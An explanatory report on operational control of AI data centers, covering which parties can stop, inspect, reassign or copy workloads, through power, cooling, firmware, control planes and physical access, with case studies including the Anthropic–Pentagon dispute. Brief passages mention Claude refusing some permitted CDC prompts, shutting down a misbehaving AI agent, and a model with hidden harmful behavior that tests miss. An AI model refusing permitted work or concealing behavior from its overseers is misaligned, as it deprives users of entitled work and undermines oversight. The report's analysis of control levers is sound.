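# Who can stop, inspect, reassign or copy AI workloads in data centers

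## The layers of an AI data center and who runs each

An AI data center is a building, or a campus of buildings, that houses large numbers of computers specialized for artificial intelligence and supplies them with electricity, cooling and network connections. Companies use these computers mainly for training and inference. Training produces an AI model by repeatedly adjusting its model weights, the numbers that make up the model. Inference runs the finished model to answer requests. A workload is a program that does either job, and a tenant is a party whose workload runs in someone else's building or on someone else's machines.

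Several companies usually share the work of running an AI data center, and the layers each one runs determine whether it can stop a workload, read it, copy it out or give its machines to another customer. *From Cloud to Compliance* (Kurzer, Chally and colleagues), an overview from the law firm Vinson & Elkins, describes outside service providers as practically unavoidable: a utility may sell the power, telecom companies the connectivity, a manufacturer or leasing company the servers, and consultants the upkeep. The owner of the building may therefore know nothing about the programs running inside it, while a cloud company that could delete any of those programs may have no access to the electrical room.

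### From the grid connection to the model weights

The bottom layer is the site, meaning the land and its power connection, either to the electricity grid or, at some projects, to a dedicated plant on the premises. The connection must carry more power than the computers use because cooling and power conversion also consume electricity. At Delta Forge 1, a campus in the southern United States where construction began in January 2026, Applied Digital (2026) plans 430 MW of utility power for up to 300 MW of critical IT load (the power available to the computing equipment).

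Inside the building, switchgear, backup batteries and generators supply power to the racks, the tall cabinets that hold the servers. Each rack has power shelves, which in NVIDIA's GB200 design convert alternating current into direct current at about 50 volts. Nearly all of this electricity becomes heat. Air cooling can handle roughly 20 to 30 kW per rack, according to *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026). Current AI racks draw several times as much, so pumps push liquid through cold plates on the chips. In a rack that Lenovo sells with NVIDIA's newer GB300 chips, liquid carries away about 90% of the heat and air the rest. The facility operator is the party that runs the building, its power, its cooling and its doors.

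The computers in a data center are servers. Each contains ordinary processors, AI accelerators (chips that perform the same arithmetic on many numbers at once), networking hardware and storage, according to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024). Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs). In the Lenovo rack, 18 servers hold a total of 72 GPUs, and nine switch trays connect the GPUs so closely that they work as a single computing domain.

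Below the operating system, every server runs firmware, the software stored on its chips and boards. The hardware usually accepts new firmware only if the vendor has cryptographically signed it, so updates still depend on the vendor long after the sale. Each server also contains a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small second computer with its own network port. An administrator can use it to remotely check the hardware, switch the server off or reinstall its operating system, even when that operating system isn't working.

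A cloud operator is the company that runs the servers and the software that assigns them to customers. It needs a boundary between itself and whoever is using a given server. One boundary is the hypervisor, software below the customer's operating system that divides a server into virtual machines. Another is the data processing unit (DPU), a separate computer on the server's network card. CoreWeave, a cloud operator that specializes in GPUs, describes its DPUs as a "computer-in-front-of-a-computer". CoreWeave's software runs on the DPU's processors, which are separate from the ones the customer uses. It handles firewalls and encryption and puts each server into the right customer's private network.

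With a DPU, an operator can leave out the hypervisor and rent the server as bare metal, so the customer's own operating system runs directly on it. SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX 2.0*, a rating of GPU clouds, contrasts CoreWeave's bare-metal machines with those of Nebius and Crusoe, which also rent out whole servers but keep a hypervisor, partly because virtual machines start faster and their storage is easier to back up and copy. A server with a hypervisor may therefore still have only one customer.

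The control plane sits above the individual servers and consists of the management software and accounts an operator uses to create, assign, suspend and delete machines. Heim and colleagues describe scheduling software that matches customers' requests to hardware, and a monitoring system that tracks power consumption, temperature and network status. An operator needs to know which customer is using which machines, and for how long, at least for billing.

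Networks run through all of these layers. Fast links join the GPUs within a rack, a cluster network joins the racks, and a slower management network reaches the BMCs. Carriers, the companies that transport data between sites or to the public internet, connect the building to the outside. Until recently the DPU controlled only part of this traffic. With BlueField-4, NVIDIA has extended the DPU's control to the network between servers, so a cloud operator can set the rules for everything that enters or leaves a server, even one that a tenant runs as bare metal.

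The tenant runs the top layer, which consists of the training or inference software, the data, the model weights, and often the operating system. Because weights are files, anyone who obtains them can run the model on suitable hardware elsewhere, whereas a stolen login to the machines stops working once the operator closes the account.

### Four ways to divide the layers

The clearest legal distinction is between the building and the machines. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024), on sustainability reporting, defines three kinds of data center. The operator of an enterprise data center manages everything from the building to the computing services for a single company. A colocation operator sells space, security, network access, power and cooling to customers who install and manage their own servers. A co-hosting operator supplies the servers as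 well. The co-hosting category is too coarse for AI because it covers both tenants that control their rented machines down to the hardware and tenants that only upload a program.

A company that runs its own site controls almost every layer itself. Some leading AI developers do this, and Heim and colleagues point out that it makes regulation harder. The developer and the supplier of computing are essentially the same entity, so no independent supplier can check on the customer or cut it off. The company still buys chips whose firmware only the vendor can sign, and it usually depends on a utility and network carriers.

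In colocation, the tenant brings its own servers, and the facility operator doesn't need an account on any of them. But leases vary, and Kurzer and colleagues describe services ranging from power and environmental controls to full third-party management of the servers and IT staffing. A tenant that buys the full package gives outsiders much of the access that colocation would otherwise deny them.

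In bare-metal rental, the provider and the customer each control parts of the same server. When Lambda, another GPU cloud, rents out its bare metal instances, the customer gets direct use of the processors, memory, GPUs and disk, with no hypervisor in between. Lambda keeps control of the DPU and the BMC. It runs the DPU in a mode that shields it from the customer's operating system, and the DPU presents the server with its boot disk. Through the BMC, Lambda monitors the hardware and controls the start-up sequence. Other bare-metal deals give the tenant more control. Lambda writes that some of its performance-focused customers, including frontier labs, want direct control of firmware, and that the largest AI organizations operate their own clouds on hardware from Lambda. The term "bare metal" alone therefore doesn't show who controls the BMC.

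In a managed cloud, the operator runs the servers and offers them as virtual machines or as a finished service. *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), the standard definition from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes the services by what the customer controls. With infrastructure as a service, the customer controls the operating system, storage and applications, and possibly a few network settings, such as a firewall on its own machine. With platform as a service, the customer controls only the applications it deploys and possibly some settings of their environment. With software as a service, the customer uses the provider's application and can change little beyond its own user settings.

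The table shows who usually has operational control of each layer, meaning they can change what the hardware does now without anyone else's cooperation. In the last two columns, "operator" means the cloud operator.

| Layer | Own site | Colocation | Bare-metal rental | Managed cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building, power, cooling | Company | Facility operator | Facility operator, or the operator if it runs the building | Facility operator, or the operator if it runs the building |
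| Servers and accelerators | Company | Tenant | Operator | Operator |
| BMC | Company | Tenant | Usually operator | Operator |
| Firmware signing | Vendor | Vendor | Vendor | Vendor |
| Hypervisor or DPU | Company | Tenant | Operator (DPU only) | Operator |
| Control plane | Company | Tenant | Operator | Operator |
| Network inside the cluster | Company | Tenant | Operator | Operator |
| Links to the outside | Carriers | Carriers | Carriers | Carriers |
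| Operating system | Company | Tenant | Tenant | Tenant or operator, by service |
| Workload and weights | Company | Tenant | Tenant | Tenant, except in software as a service |

Two of these arrangements can apply to the same servers. A cloud operator may lease space for its servers in a colocation building and rent those servers to its own customers.

### Training and inference

How much a party can do from its layer also depends on the kind of workload. In a large training run, thousands of accelerators each compute part of every step, and in the usual method they must all exchange results before starting the next one. Switching off a few racks can therefore halt a run that fills a hall. Engineers save checkpoints, copies of the run's state from which it can resume, so an interruption typically means losing the work done since the last checkpoint and waiting for working machines.

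Finding those machines somewhere else is harder. Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that training large AI systems required physically co-located chips. Two years later, Cruzes treats fast optical links between sites as the backbone of distributed AI, yet still rates the portability of training as low because the accelerators must exchange results within strict limits on delay. The ratings are qualitative and not based on measurements, but the reasoning is sound. A tenant that moves a checkpoint over a network still needs a hall full of closely connected GPUs at the new site. Whoever can shut down the original hall therefore has considerable power over the run, unless the tenant has a comparable cluster available.

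For inference, the tenant runs many copies of the same model, each on its own GPU or group of GPUs, and each copy answers different requests. If one rack fails, the other copies carry on with less total capacity. Cruzes rates inference as moderately portable, since operators can replicate it but have to stay close enough to users to answer quickly. If a tenant runs copies at several sites under several operators, it is hard for any one operator to stop them all. But this also puts the model's weights on more companies' machines, so there are more places from which someone might copy the model.

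### A lab that rents 100 MW

In a fictional example, an AI lab rents 100 MW of computing as bare metal from a cloud operator. The cloud operator owns the servers, but a third company owns and runs the building that houses them. The lab uses the servers for training and, at other times, for inference.

Lenovo gives a power draw of 135 kW for its 72-GPU rack. At that draw, 100 MW feeds about 740 racks, which hold about 53,000 GPUs in some 13,300 servers, each with its own BMC and DPU. This count is generous because the same rack can peak at 155 kW, at which 100 MW would feed only about 645 racks, or 46,000 GPUs. The count also leaves out the equipment around the racks. NVIDIA's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture*, a reference design for the earlier GB200 racks, allots 1.2 MW to each building block, and a copy of the documentation at Manuals.plus (2025) puts eight racks in a block. That is 150 kW per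 rack, while NVIDIA gives roughly 120 kW for the rack alone. The difference presumably covers equipment such as network, storage and management hardware. The same 25% allowance would reduce the lab's share to about 590 racks and 43,000 GPUs. The round figures of 740 racks and 53,000 GPUs are good enough for asking who can switch them off. With the ratio that Applied Digital plans at Delta Forge 1, the building would need a grid connection of a little over 140 MW.

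One existing deal of this type and size is at a campus in Ellendale, North Dakota, where CoreWeave leased 250 MW in May 2025 and a further 150 MW that August, according to Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI data centers. The landlord, Applied Digital, brought the first building to its full 100 MW of critical IT load in November 2025 (Applied Digital, 2025) and had 175 MW live across the campus by July 2026 (Applied Digital, 2026). Epoch AI estimates that the first 50 MW provided computing equal to about 69,000 of NVIDIA's older H100 chips and cost about $1.9 billion.

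In the fictional case, the facility operator runs the breakers, the pumps and the doors. The cloud operator runs the BMCs, the DPUs, the control plane and the network between the racks. The lab's staff run the operating system and the software above it, and may never enter the building. The lab has a contract with the cloud operator, which has a lease with the facility operator. The lab and the facility operator may have no agreement with each other.

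## What counts as operational control

In the fictional case, the facility operator's staff can halt the lab's training run by opening a breaker. They have operational control because they can change what the hardware does now without anyone else's cooperation. The breaker is their lever, the specific technical means of exercising that control. Other levers include an administrator account and the key a vendor uses to sign firmware.

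### Ownership, contracts and legal authority

Ownership doesn't reliably show who has operational control. A leasing company may own a hall full of servers without having a login to any of them. An AI lab owns its model weights, but as Cruzes points out, legal rights over models and data determine who formally controls them, not whether anyone can run them at scale.

A contractual right depends on someone else to honor it. If a cloud operator agrees to provide a lab with two years of service and then switches the machines off in the third month, the lab can sue, but it can't switch them back on. Legal authority also depends on other people to carry it out. A court can order the cloud operator to suspend the lab's account, but someone at the company still has to do it.

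A person or company can have operational control without the right to use it. An intruder with a stolen administrator password has it until somebody locks the account, and a cloud operator has it even when using it breaches the operator's own contract.

Because the definition includes the word "now", it excludes influence over the future. A landlord that refuses to renew a lease may hurt the tenant badly, but the current workload keeps running. The definition also treats a company as one party, so a company acting on a government's order counts as "someone else", but an engineer acting on a manager's order does not. This distinction is somewhat artificial, since engineers can refuse orders too.

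### Four powers

The power to stop is the ability to end or pause a workload, for example by opening a breaker or deleting a virtual machine. Cutting a building's external network links can also stop an inference service for its users, even though the GPUs stay on.

A party can inspect a workload if it can see what the workload is doing. The party may see only outward signs, such as power draw, or it may see the prompts, training data or weights themselves. A power meter can show that a hall is busy without revealing which model is running there.

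The power to reassign is the ability to give machines to another workload. It requires a way to stop whatever is running on them, which a circuit breaker provides, and a way to start something else, which it doesn't.

The power to copy out is the ability to move data, checkpoints or weights to a place the copier controls. Closing the copier's account afterwards doesn't remove the copy. Someone can copy a file without being able to read it. If the tenant encrypted the weights and kept the key, the copier can't run them.

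Inspecting and copying a workload count as operational control because reading a server's memory or duplicating its disk usually means making the machine do something its tenant didn't ask for. They fit the definition less neatly than stopping or reassigning a workload, since the workload may continue undisturbed. A passive tap on a network cable is a borderline case because it doesn't change how the hardware behaves, but whoever installed it can read the traffic without anyone's cooperation.

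### Five questions about a lever

Two parties may both be able to stop the same workload and still have very different levers. Five questions help to compare them.

Levers differ in whose cooperation they need and how fast they act. A facility operator can open a breaker by itself, but a vendor that has signed a new firmware version usually needs an operator to install it. A tenant with a day's warning can save a checkpoint and perhaps arrange machines elsewhere, but without warning it loses whatever it hasn't saved.

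Controls differ in how narrowly their users can target them. A breaker cuts power to everything on its circuit, including other tenants' equipment, while a control plane can single out one customer or machine. Precision matters less for stopping a large training run, because stopping a few racks stops the whole run.

Forms of control also differ in whether anyone can undo their effects. If someone cuts power to servers by opening a breaker, closing it brings them back. Deleting the only checkpoint is permanent, and so is copying out the weights, because nobody can be sure of retrieving every copy. Finally, forms of control differ in whether others notice them. A power cut to a data hall is obvious, but a tenant may never learn that someone copied a disk, and so would have no reason to respond.

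### Legal and operational sovereignty

Writers on AI sovereignty, the question of how far a country or company can run AI without depending on outsiders, have drawn a similar line between formal and practical control. Cruzes, an optical network engineer, separates legal sovereignty, which concerns jurisdiction, compliance and formal ownership, from operational sovereignty, the ability to observe the state of a system, make decisions about it, validate them and act on them within physical and policy limits. He therefore emphasizes telemetry, the continuous stream of measurements from machines, networks and power systems. Telemetry affects how narrowly an operator can act, because an operator that can't see which racks serve which customer can't single out one customer.

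Cruzes's concept of operational sovereignty is broader than operational control because it includes the ability to build and expand, so a region without enough electricity lacks it regardless of what the region owns. It also allows some dependence on others, since Cruzes asks only that a party avoid "excessive reliance on external actors". It is narrower because it describes the ability to run a system well and gives little weight to the ability to disrupt one. The facility operator has little operational sovereignty over the lab's training run but can still end it by opening the breaker. The paper is a conceptual tutorial that bases its distinction on engineering argument and does not test it against actual disputes.

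*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) examines legal jurisdiction over data centers outside the United States by looking at which countries' companies operate them. Under international law, a state can claim authority over what happens in its territory (the territorial principle) and over its own citizens and companies even when they act abroad (the nationality principle). A data center in Kenya run by an American company may therefore be subject to claims from both governments.

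The researchers asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, the same question about "sovereign compute projects" for each of 193 countries, and searched by hand where it returned nothing clear. They reviewed every entry manually. The dataset contains 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, worth about $360 billion. Collection ended in the third quarter of 2024. Few projects disclosed their computing capacity, so the researchers used investment value as a stand-in.

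| Operator | Share of all projects | Share of all value | Share of AI projects | Share of AI value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US company | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Local company elsewhere | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | Negligible | 1% | 0% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

The unidentified projects in the last row make every other figure less certain. US companies' share of the total value would stay at 48% if they operated none of these projects and rise to 84% if they operated all of them. The researchers acknowledge that public sources also undercount Chinese projects, and a search for "sovereign" projects probably favors those that governments like to publicize. The finding that US-operated projects are larger on average than the others seems more reliable than any single percentage.

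Even a complete dataset would show little about operational control, because Richardson and colleagues counted a company as an operator if it either ran the data center or provided cloud services there. A company that runs the building can cut the power, while a cloud provider can also reassign the machines and perhaps read what is on them. An operator's nationality identifies a government that could give it an order, but the order works only if the operator obeys. As the researchers note, a claim of jurisdiction becomes control only through enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing international agreements. The dataset therefore shows which companies governments might try to compel, but not what those companies could do to the workloads.

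### The Pentagon and the "operational veto"

In 2026, US courts had to consider whether Anthropic could still control its AI model, Claude, once it was running on someone else's machines. In November 2024, Anthropic had partnered with the software company Palantir and Amazon Web Services to offer Claude to defense and intelligence agencies, and deployment in classified environments followed, according to Open's *The Claude War*. From March 2025, the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, used a version named Claude Gov. The usage policy prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

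The Pentagon then demanded a contract that allowed all lawful uses, and Anthropic refused to give up those two restrictions. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to declare the company a supply chain risk or to compel its services under the Defense Production Act. On February 27, 2026, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the supply chain designation.

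Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who was also negotiating the contract, made the government's technical case in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic's restrictive terms would give it an "operational veto" and that the company could disable Claude, or alter its behavior, in the middle of a military operation. Michael later explained that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call them in real time to authorize an exception to a restriction.

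The memo confused a contractual veto with a technical one. If a commander needed an exception and didn't call, the department might be in breach of its terms, but Anthropic would need a technical means of stopping the model. Anthropic's evidence was that its role ended when it handed over the model, and that it then couldn't access, alter or shut down Claude, or see what the department's staff typed into it. A monitor in Claude Gov recorded risk scores for prompts, but it couldn't intervene, and Anthropic couldn't see the scores. The company told a federal appeals court in April that it had no "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic*, a news report on the filing.

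To show that Anthropic had operational control, the government needed to identify a means of exercising it, such as an account on the classified systems, a network connection into them or a hidden mechanism that Anthropic could trigger. The official record of its decision described none. Anthropic had to show that it lacked control, and relied on sworn declarations from its own executives, which are weaker evidence than an independent inspection. But the government was in the best position to contradict them, since the model ran on its systems. It had begun an audit for software intrusions and never claimed to have found any. Its lawyers eventually told the court that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern", and the judge treated the original claim as conceded. On this evidence, Anthropic could not stop, inspect, reassign or copy Claude in those systems.

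The controls that people actually used belonged to the government. On the day of Trump's announcement, the General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on its AI platform, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude. Department of Homeland Security officials later gave instructions to block the tools at the firewall.

The government then raised the concern that Anthropic might hide something harmful in a future version of the model. This would be real influence, but it does poorly on the first two questions about a lever, because Anthropic would have to train a replacement model and the department would have to test, approve and install it. It is harder to say whether anyone would notice. The government called AI models inherently opaque, and tests can miss a behavior that appears only in rare conditions. The court answered only that the government had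 offered no evidence that its existing tests were inadequate.

Restrictions that a developer openly trains into a model are harder to classify. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts until Anthropic and its partners worked out a fix. Nobody at Anthropic had to intervene to cause the refusals, because training had already shaped the model's responses. Such refusals can frustrate a user as much as a remote shutdown would. They aren't operational control, because the supplier can't change them once the model is on the customer's machines, and the customer can test for them before relying on the model.

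The courts split partly because the government had used two statutes that define supply chain risk differently. In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set aside the designation made under the first statute, which covers an "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system. The judge read that statute as aimed at covert acts and found no basis for suspecting that Anthropic planned any. She also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism.

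On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted 2-1 to uphold the designation under the second statute. That law also covers "any person" who may "otherwise manipulate" a product, and the majority held that training restrictions into Claude qualified, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). The majority said the test turned "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate", like the words around it in the statute, should cover only subversive or deceptive acts.

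The ruling therefore doesn't establish that Anthropic could intervene in a deployed model. It uses a wider idea of control, under which the government can exclude a supplier over how it designs its product. The analysis in National Law Review warns that the same reasoning could apply to any software provider that can cut off a customer for non-payment or push out updates. Unlike Anthropic in this case, such a provider may well have operational control, so the legal category would cover suppliers with and without it.

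Thayer (2026) made a practical argument for the government's side in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute. He argued that a military can't safely depend on a vendor that reserves control over lawful uses of its technology. That is a reason to choose another vendor, and Anthropic agrees that the Pentagon may do so. In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), Anthropic wrote that "The Department may choose its contractors," but objected to the use of a sabotage law for that purpose.

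Anthropic asked the appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. On November 18 the government urged the full court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse (2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). For now the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department, but other federal agencies can still use it.

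## Power, cooling and physical access

The company that runs a data center building has no influence over the models used there, but its staff can stop the machines within seconds. By contrast, Anthropic had shaped the model in the Pentagon dispute but couldn't switch it off.

### From the substation to the rack

Electricity reaches a large site over a high-voltage transmission line. At a substation on or beside the site, transformers lower the voltage, and switchgear (cabinets of large circuit breakers) divides the supply among buildings and halls. The current then passes through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), a bank of batteries that takes over at once if the supply fails. Distribution units or overhead metal bars carry the current to the racks. Someone can open the circuit at each of these points. The table shows a typical arrangement for a building like the one in the fictional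 case, where a facility operator houses a cloud operator's servers.

| Where the circuit opens | Who can open it | What loses its supply | What can keep the machines running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission line or substation | Utility | Whole site | Batteries, then generators or an on-site power plant |
| Main switchgear | Facility operator | A building or several halls | Batteries, and generators that connect below the open breaker |
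| UPS output | Facility operator | A hall or a block of racks | A second feed |
| Distribution unit or rack breaker | Facility operator, sometimes the cloud operator | A row or a single rack | A second feed |
| Power shelf or single server | Cloud operator, also remotely | One rack or server | Nothing |

Batteries and generators protect only against a power cut upstream of them. If the utility disconnects the site, the batteries carry the load for a few minutes while diesel generators start, and the generators then run for as long as they have fuel. A large diesel generator yields very roughly 4 kWh per liter, so a site the size of the fictional one, which draws about 140 MW, would burn about 35,000 liters an hour, or 840,000 a day. A utility can therefore stop a fully backed-up data center only slowly, and perhaps not at all if fuel trucks keep arriving.

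The facility operator can open breakers downstream of the batteries, so the batteries can't keep the servers running. Many halls supply each rack from two separate feeds, and staff would have to open the breakers on both. The servers then lose power at once, and the tenant has no time to save anything.

The facility operator can cut power to a particular user only if it knows which racks that user occupies. It knows which racks belong to each of its own customers, if only because it bills them for power. But in the fictional case its customer is the cloud operator, and a breaker panel doesn't show which racks the cloud operator has rented to the lab. Cutting power to one block of eight racks, about 1% of the lab's power, would interrupt a training run, but the lab's engineers could restart it on the remaining racks. Cutting power to the whole hall would stop the run until the power returned.

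Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organization RAND, told USA TODAY that a "kill switch" for a single data center could be "trivially easy" and might amount to pulling a plug. He was less sure that a company would use one against its own misbehaving AI agent. Shutting off a data center stops everything else running there, which exposes the company to liability and angry customers. He argued that it may never be rational for the people in charge of the switch to use it unless they are liable for failing to do so.

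### Emergency disconnection in Texas

Texas requires large new customers to accept disconnection in an emergency as a condition of connecting to its grid. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*, which took effect on June 20, 2025, applies where the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) operates the grid, which is most of the state. Its main standards cover new or expanded connections of more than 75 MW at a single site. The state's Public Utility Commission may lower that threshold but not raise it.

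The provision on forced power cuts covers customers of any size that connect at transmission voltage after December 31, 2025, except certain critical industrial and natural gas facilities. Their utility must have a protocol for reducing their load during "firm load shed", when the grid is so short of power that utilities cut off customers who expect uninterrupted supply. The utility must install any equipment this requires before the customer connects. It must also confer with the customer, as far as feasible, to coordinate the reduction.

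Once ERCOT has used nearly all the services it can buy on the market, it may direct the utility to make some sites above the threshold either start their backup generators or reduce their load. This applies to sites whose generators can serve at least half of their demand. Both options have the same effect on the grid, but the choice determines whether a tenant's workload keeps running. The law also creates a voluntary service in which ERCOT pays customers of at least 75 MW to cut their demand on at least 24 hours' notice.

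The strictest rules apply to large data centers that share a grid connection with an existing power plant. They must be able to drop their entire load within 30 minutes of ERCOT's instruction, without compensation, according to the law firm White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers*. On July 24, 2026, the Public Utility Commission of Texas (PUCT) applied this rule to a 260 MW AI data center in Armstrong County that the cloud company Crusoe had proposed to develop with Google beside a 265.5 MW wind farm. A neighboring Crusoe data center was already required to shed 265.5 MW in an emergency, and the developers called a second obligation double-counting. The commission disagreed because, if only one data center shut down, the other would use the wind farm's output and none of it would reach the grid.

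Crusoe also argued that shutting down on 30 minutes' notice would cause hardware failures across its server clusters and could lead to data loss. The commission treated this as a commercial risk that the developer had accepted in return for a faster connection, but agreed that ERCOT should give at least 60 minutes' notice when practicable. Even 30 minutes should be enough to save a checkpoint of a training run, provided the company that holds the grid connection passes the instruction through the cloud operator to the lab.

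The rule only requires a data center to leave the grid, so one with its own power supply could keep computing. White & Case expects the rule to encourage long-duration batteries and sites that generate all their own electricity. These powers apply only in grid emergencies, and they don't let ERCOT choose a data center because of what it computes. In August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centers waiting to connect, which delayed ERCOT's next study of new connections but did not change the curtailment rules.

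ERCOT relies on others to carry out its instructions. A utility with the right switching equipment has operational control over a site's grid supply, and ERCOT has the authority to tell the utility when to use that equipment.

### Cooling

Stopping the cooling stops the computers even if the power stays on. In a liquid-cooled hall, a loop of coolant runs through the racks and their cold plates. Coolant distribution units, which are cabinets containing pumps and a heat exchanger, transfer heat from this loop to a larger water loop. Chillers or cooling towers outside the building then remove the heat from the water. The facility operator usually runs the chillers and the water loop, but the distribution units may belong to the operator or to whoever owns the servers. Closing a valve can cut off a single rack, stopping a distribution unit can affect a row, and a failure of the chillers can affect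 the whole building.

How long the machines can keep running after a cooling failure depends on which part fails. In the Lenovo rack, the liquid has to carry away roughly 120 kW. If the pumps keep circulating 100 liters of water per rack but nothing cools it, the water warms by about 0.3°C per second and gains 20°C in little more than a minute. If the pumps stop, only the small amount of coolant inside the cold plates can absorb the heat. The chips then slow down, probably within seconds, and finally switch off to avoid damage. If only the chillers fail, the building's whole water supply absorbs the heat. At 100 MW, 1,000 cubic meters of water would warm by 10°C in about seven minutes.

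These times are calculated from assumed water volumes, and measured times would vary with the pipes, the storage tanks and the coolant's starting temperature. They suggest that a liquid-cooled AI hall has minutes at most if cooling fails, so operators have good reason to put pumps on battery power.

The best-known recent cooling failure developed much more slowly, at a data center in Aurora, Illinois, that CyrusOne owns and runs. It houses the trading systems of CME Group, one of the world's largest derivatives exchanges. CyrusOne first told its clients about emerging problems at 4:19 a.m. Central time on Thanksgiving Day, November 27, 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *CME Data Center Woes Started 12 Hours Before Markets Opened* (2025), which draws on a confidential analysis of the causes. CME announced that it had halted its markets at 8:41 p.m. Central time, more than 16 hours after the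 first warning (Doherty, Almeida and colleagues, 2025). The outage lasted over 10 hours and stopped trading in futures on stock indices, currencies, energy and metals.

CyrusOne initially described a chiller plant failure that affected several cooling units, in a statement quoted in TechRepublic's *Global Futures Reopen After CME Suffers Data Center Cooling Failure*. About a week later, it said the cooling system had been overloaded because on-site staff and contractors hadn't followed the standard procedure for draining the cooling towers before freezing weather, according to Energy Connects' *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025). The company has since installed additional backup cooling, according to Insurance Journal's *CME Data Center Bolsters Backup Cooling After 10-Hour Outage* (2025).

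The case shows how completely a tenant depends on the building's cooling, though nobody has suggested that CyrusOne wanted to stop its tenant. Cutting the cooling is a poor way to carry out a controlled shutdown, because an overheated hall fails at an unpredictable time and may take hours to recover. But it may suit someone who wants to hide a deliberate shutdown, because the tenant sees only rising temperatures. Here the public explanation of the cause came from the building's owner, more than a week later.

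### Doors, cages and remote hands

A colocation building usually checks people at several points, from the outer fence to the door of the data hall. A tenant's racks may stand in a locked mesh cage or a separate room. Kurzer and colleagues note that tenants may share the building's physical security, power and cooling. Because the facility operator issues the badges and runs the readers, it can usually lock a tenant out by canceling its badges.

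Many tenants have no staff on site and pay the facility operator for "remote hands", technicians who replace parts, move cables and restart machines on request. One hosting agreement between the Texas company Whinstone and its tenant Rhodium set a fee of $10,000 a month for an "Advanced Remote Hands Service". Because the operator's employees may handle a tenant's machines as part of their ordinary work, a cage around those machines does much more to keep out other tenants than to keep out the operator.

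Physical access controls work only if someone enforces them. In December 2022 Elon Musk, who had recently bought Twitter, wanted to close its data center in Sacramento. The facility belonged to the Japanese company NTT and cost Twitter more than $100 million a year, according to Business Insider. A manager told Musk that a safe move would take six to nine months. He gave her 90 days, then decided during a flight to start the move that night.

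Techdirt's *The Batshit Crazy Story Of The Day Elon Musk Decided To Personally...* quotes Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk at length on what followed. The building also held other companies' servers, and each vault required a retinal scan. A Twitter employee who was still at work let Musk's group in. Musk lifted the floor panels with a pocket knife, crawled underneath and unplugged a rack. The group had loaded four racks onto a truck when NTT's senior executives heard about it and ordered them to stop. Musk refused. His team hired a cheaper company instead of NTT's preferred movers, and two of its workers had no identification and struggled to sign in. Futurism reported that they moved more than 700 servers in three days, apparently meaning whole racks.

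Isaacson's account comes largely from Musk's side, and NTT may have seen things differently, but the closure itself is well established. SiliconANGLE's *Twitter reportedly closes Sacramento data center as part of cost-cutting initiative* (2022) relayed a New York Times report that Twitter staff had disconnected the site days before an outage of several hours that it might have helped limit. Musk later called the shutdown a mistake, because Twitter's code contained 70,000 hard-coded references to Sacramento.

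NTT could presumably have locked the doors or disabled the employee's access, but as far as the biography relates, it only gave orders and argued about floor loads. Twitter, the tenant, had the practical advantage because its people were already inside. Twitter was supposed to wipe the servers before they left, but the team learned this too late and the wiping software wasn't working, so the machines traveled to Oregon with user data on them, secured with padlocks from a hardware store. The US Department of Justice later cited the episode in a court filing over the Federal Trade Commission's investigation of how Twitter protected personal data, as Techdirt's *DOJ To Court* describes. Liquid-cooled AI racks would be harder to remove this way because someone has to disconnect their coolant lines first.

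### Whinstone and Rhodium

The clearest recent example of a host cutting off a tenant comes from bitcoin mining, in which companies run specialized computers to earn new bitcoin. Like AI labs, miners use large amounts of power, often in buildings that other companies run. The host, Whinstone, cut off Rhodium, a miner that had invested about $150 million in its operation at Whinstone's site in Rockdale, Texas. Rhodium held ten-year contracts there for power at a fixed price that had become very favorable to it. Riot Platforms, which has owned Whinstone since 2021, is also a bitcoin miner.

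Whinstone sued some of the Rhodium companies in May 2023 over fees it claimed they owed. The trial court sent the dispute to arbitration, and Whinstone failed to get a higher court to reverse that decision. On the next business day, November 27, 2023, Whinstone sent a notice of termination and turned off Rhodium's power. Its private security guards also entered the 125 MW operation to remove Rhodium's employees, according to Bitcoin Magazine's *Texas Bitcoin Mining Operation Shut Down By Host's Armed Security*.

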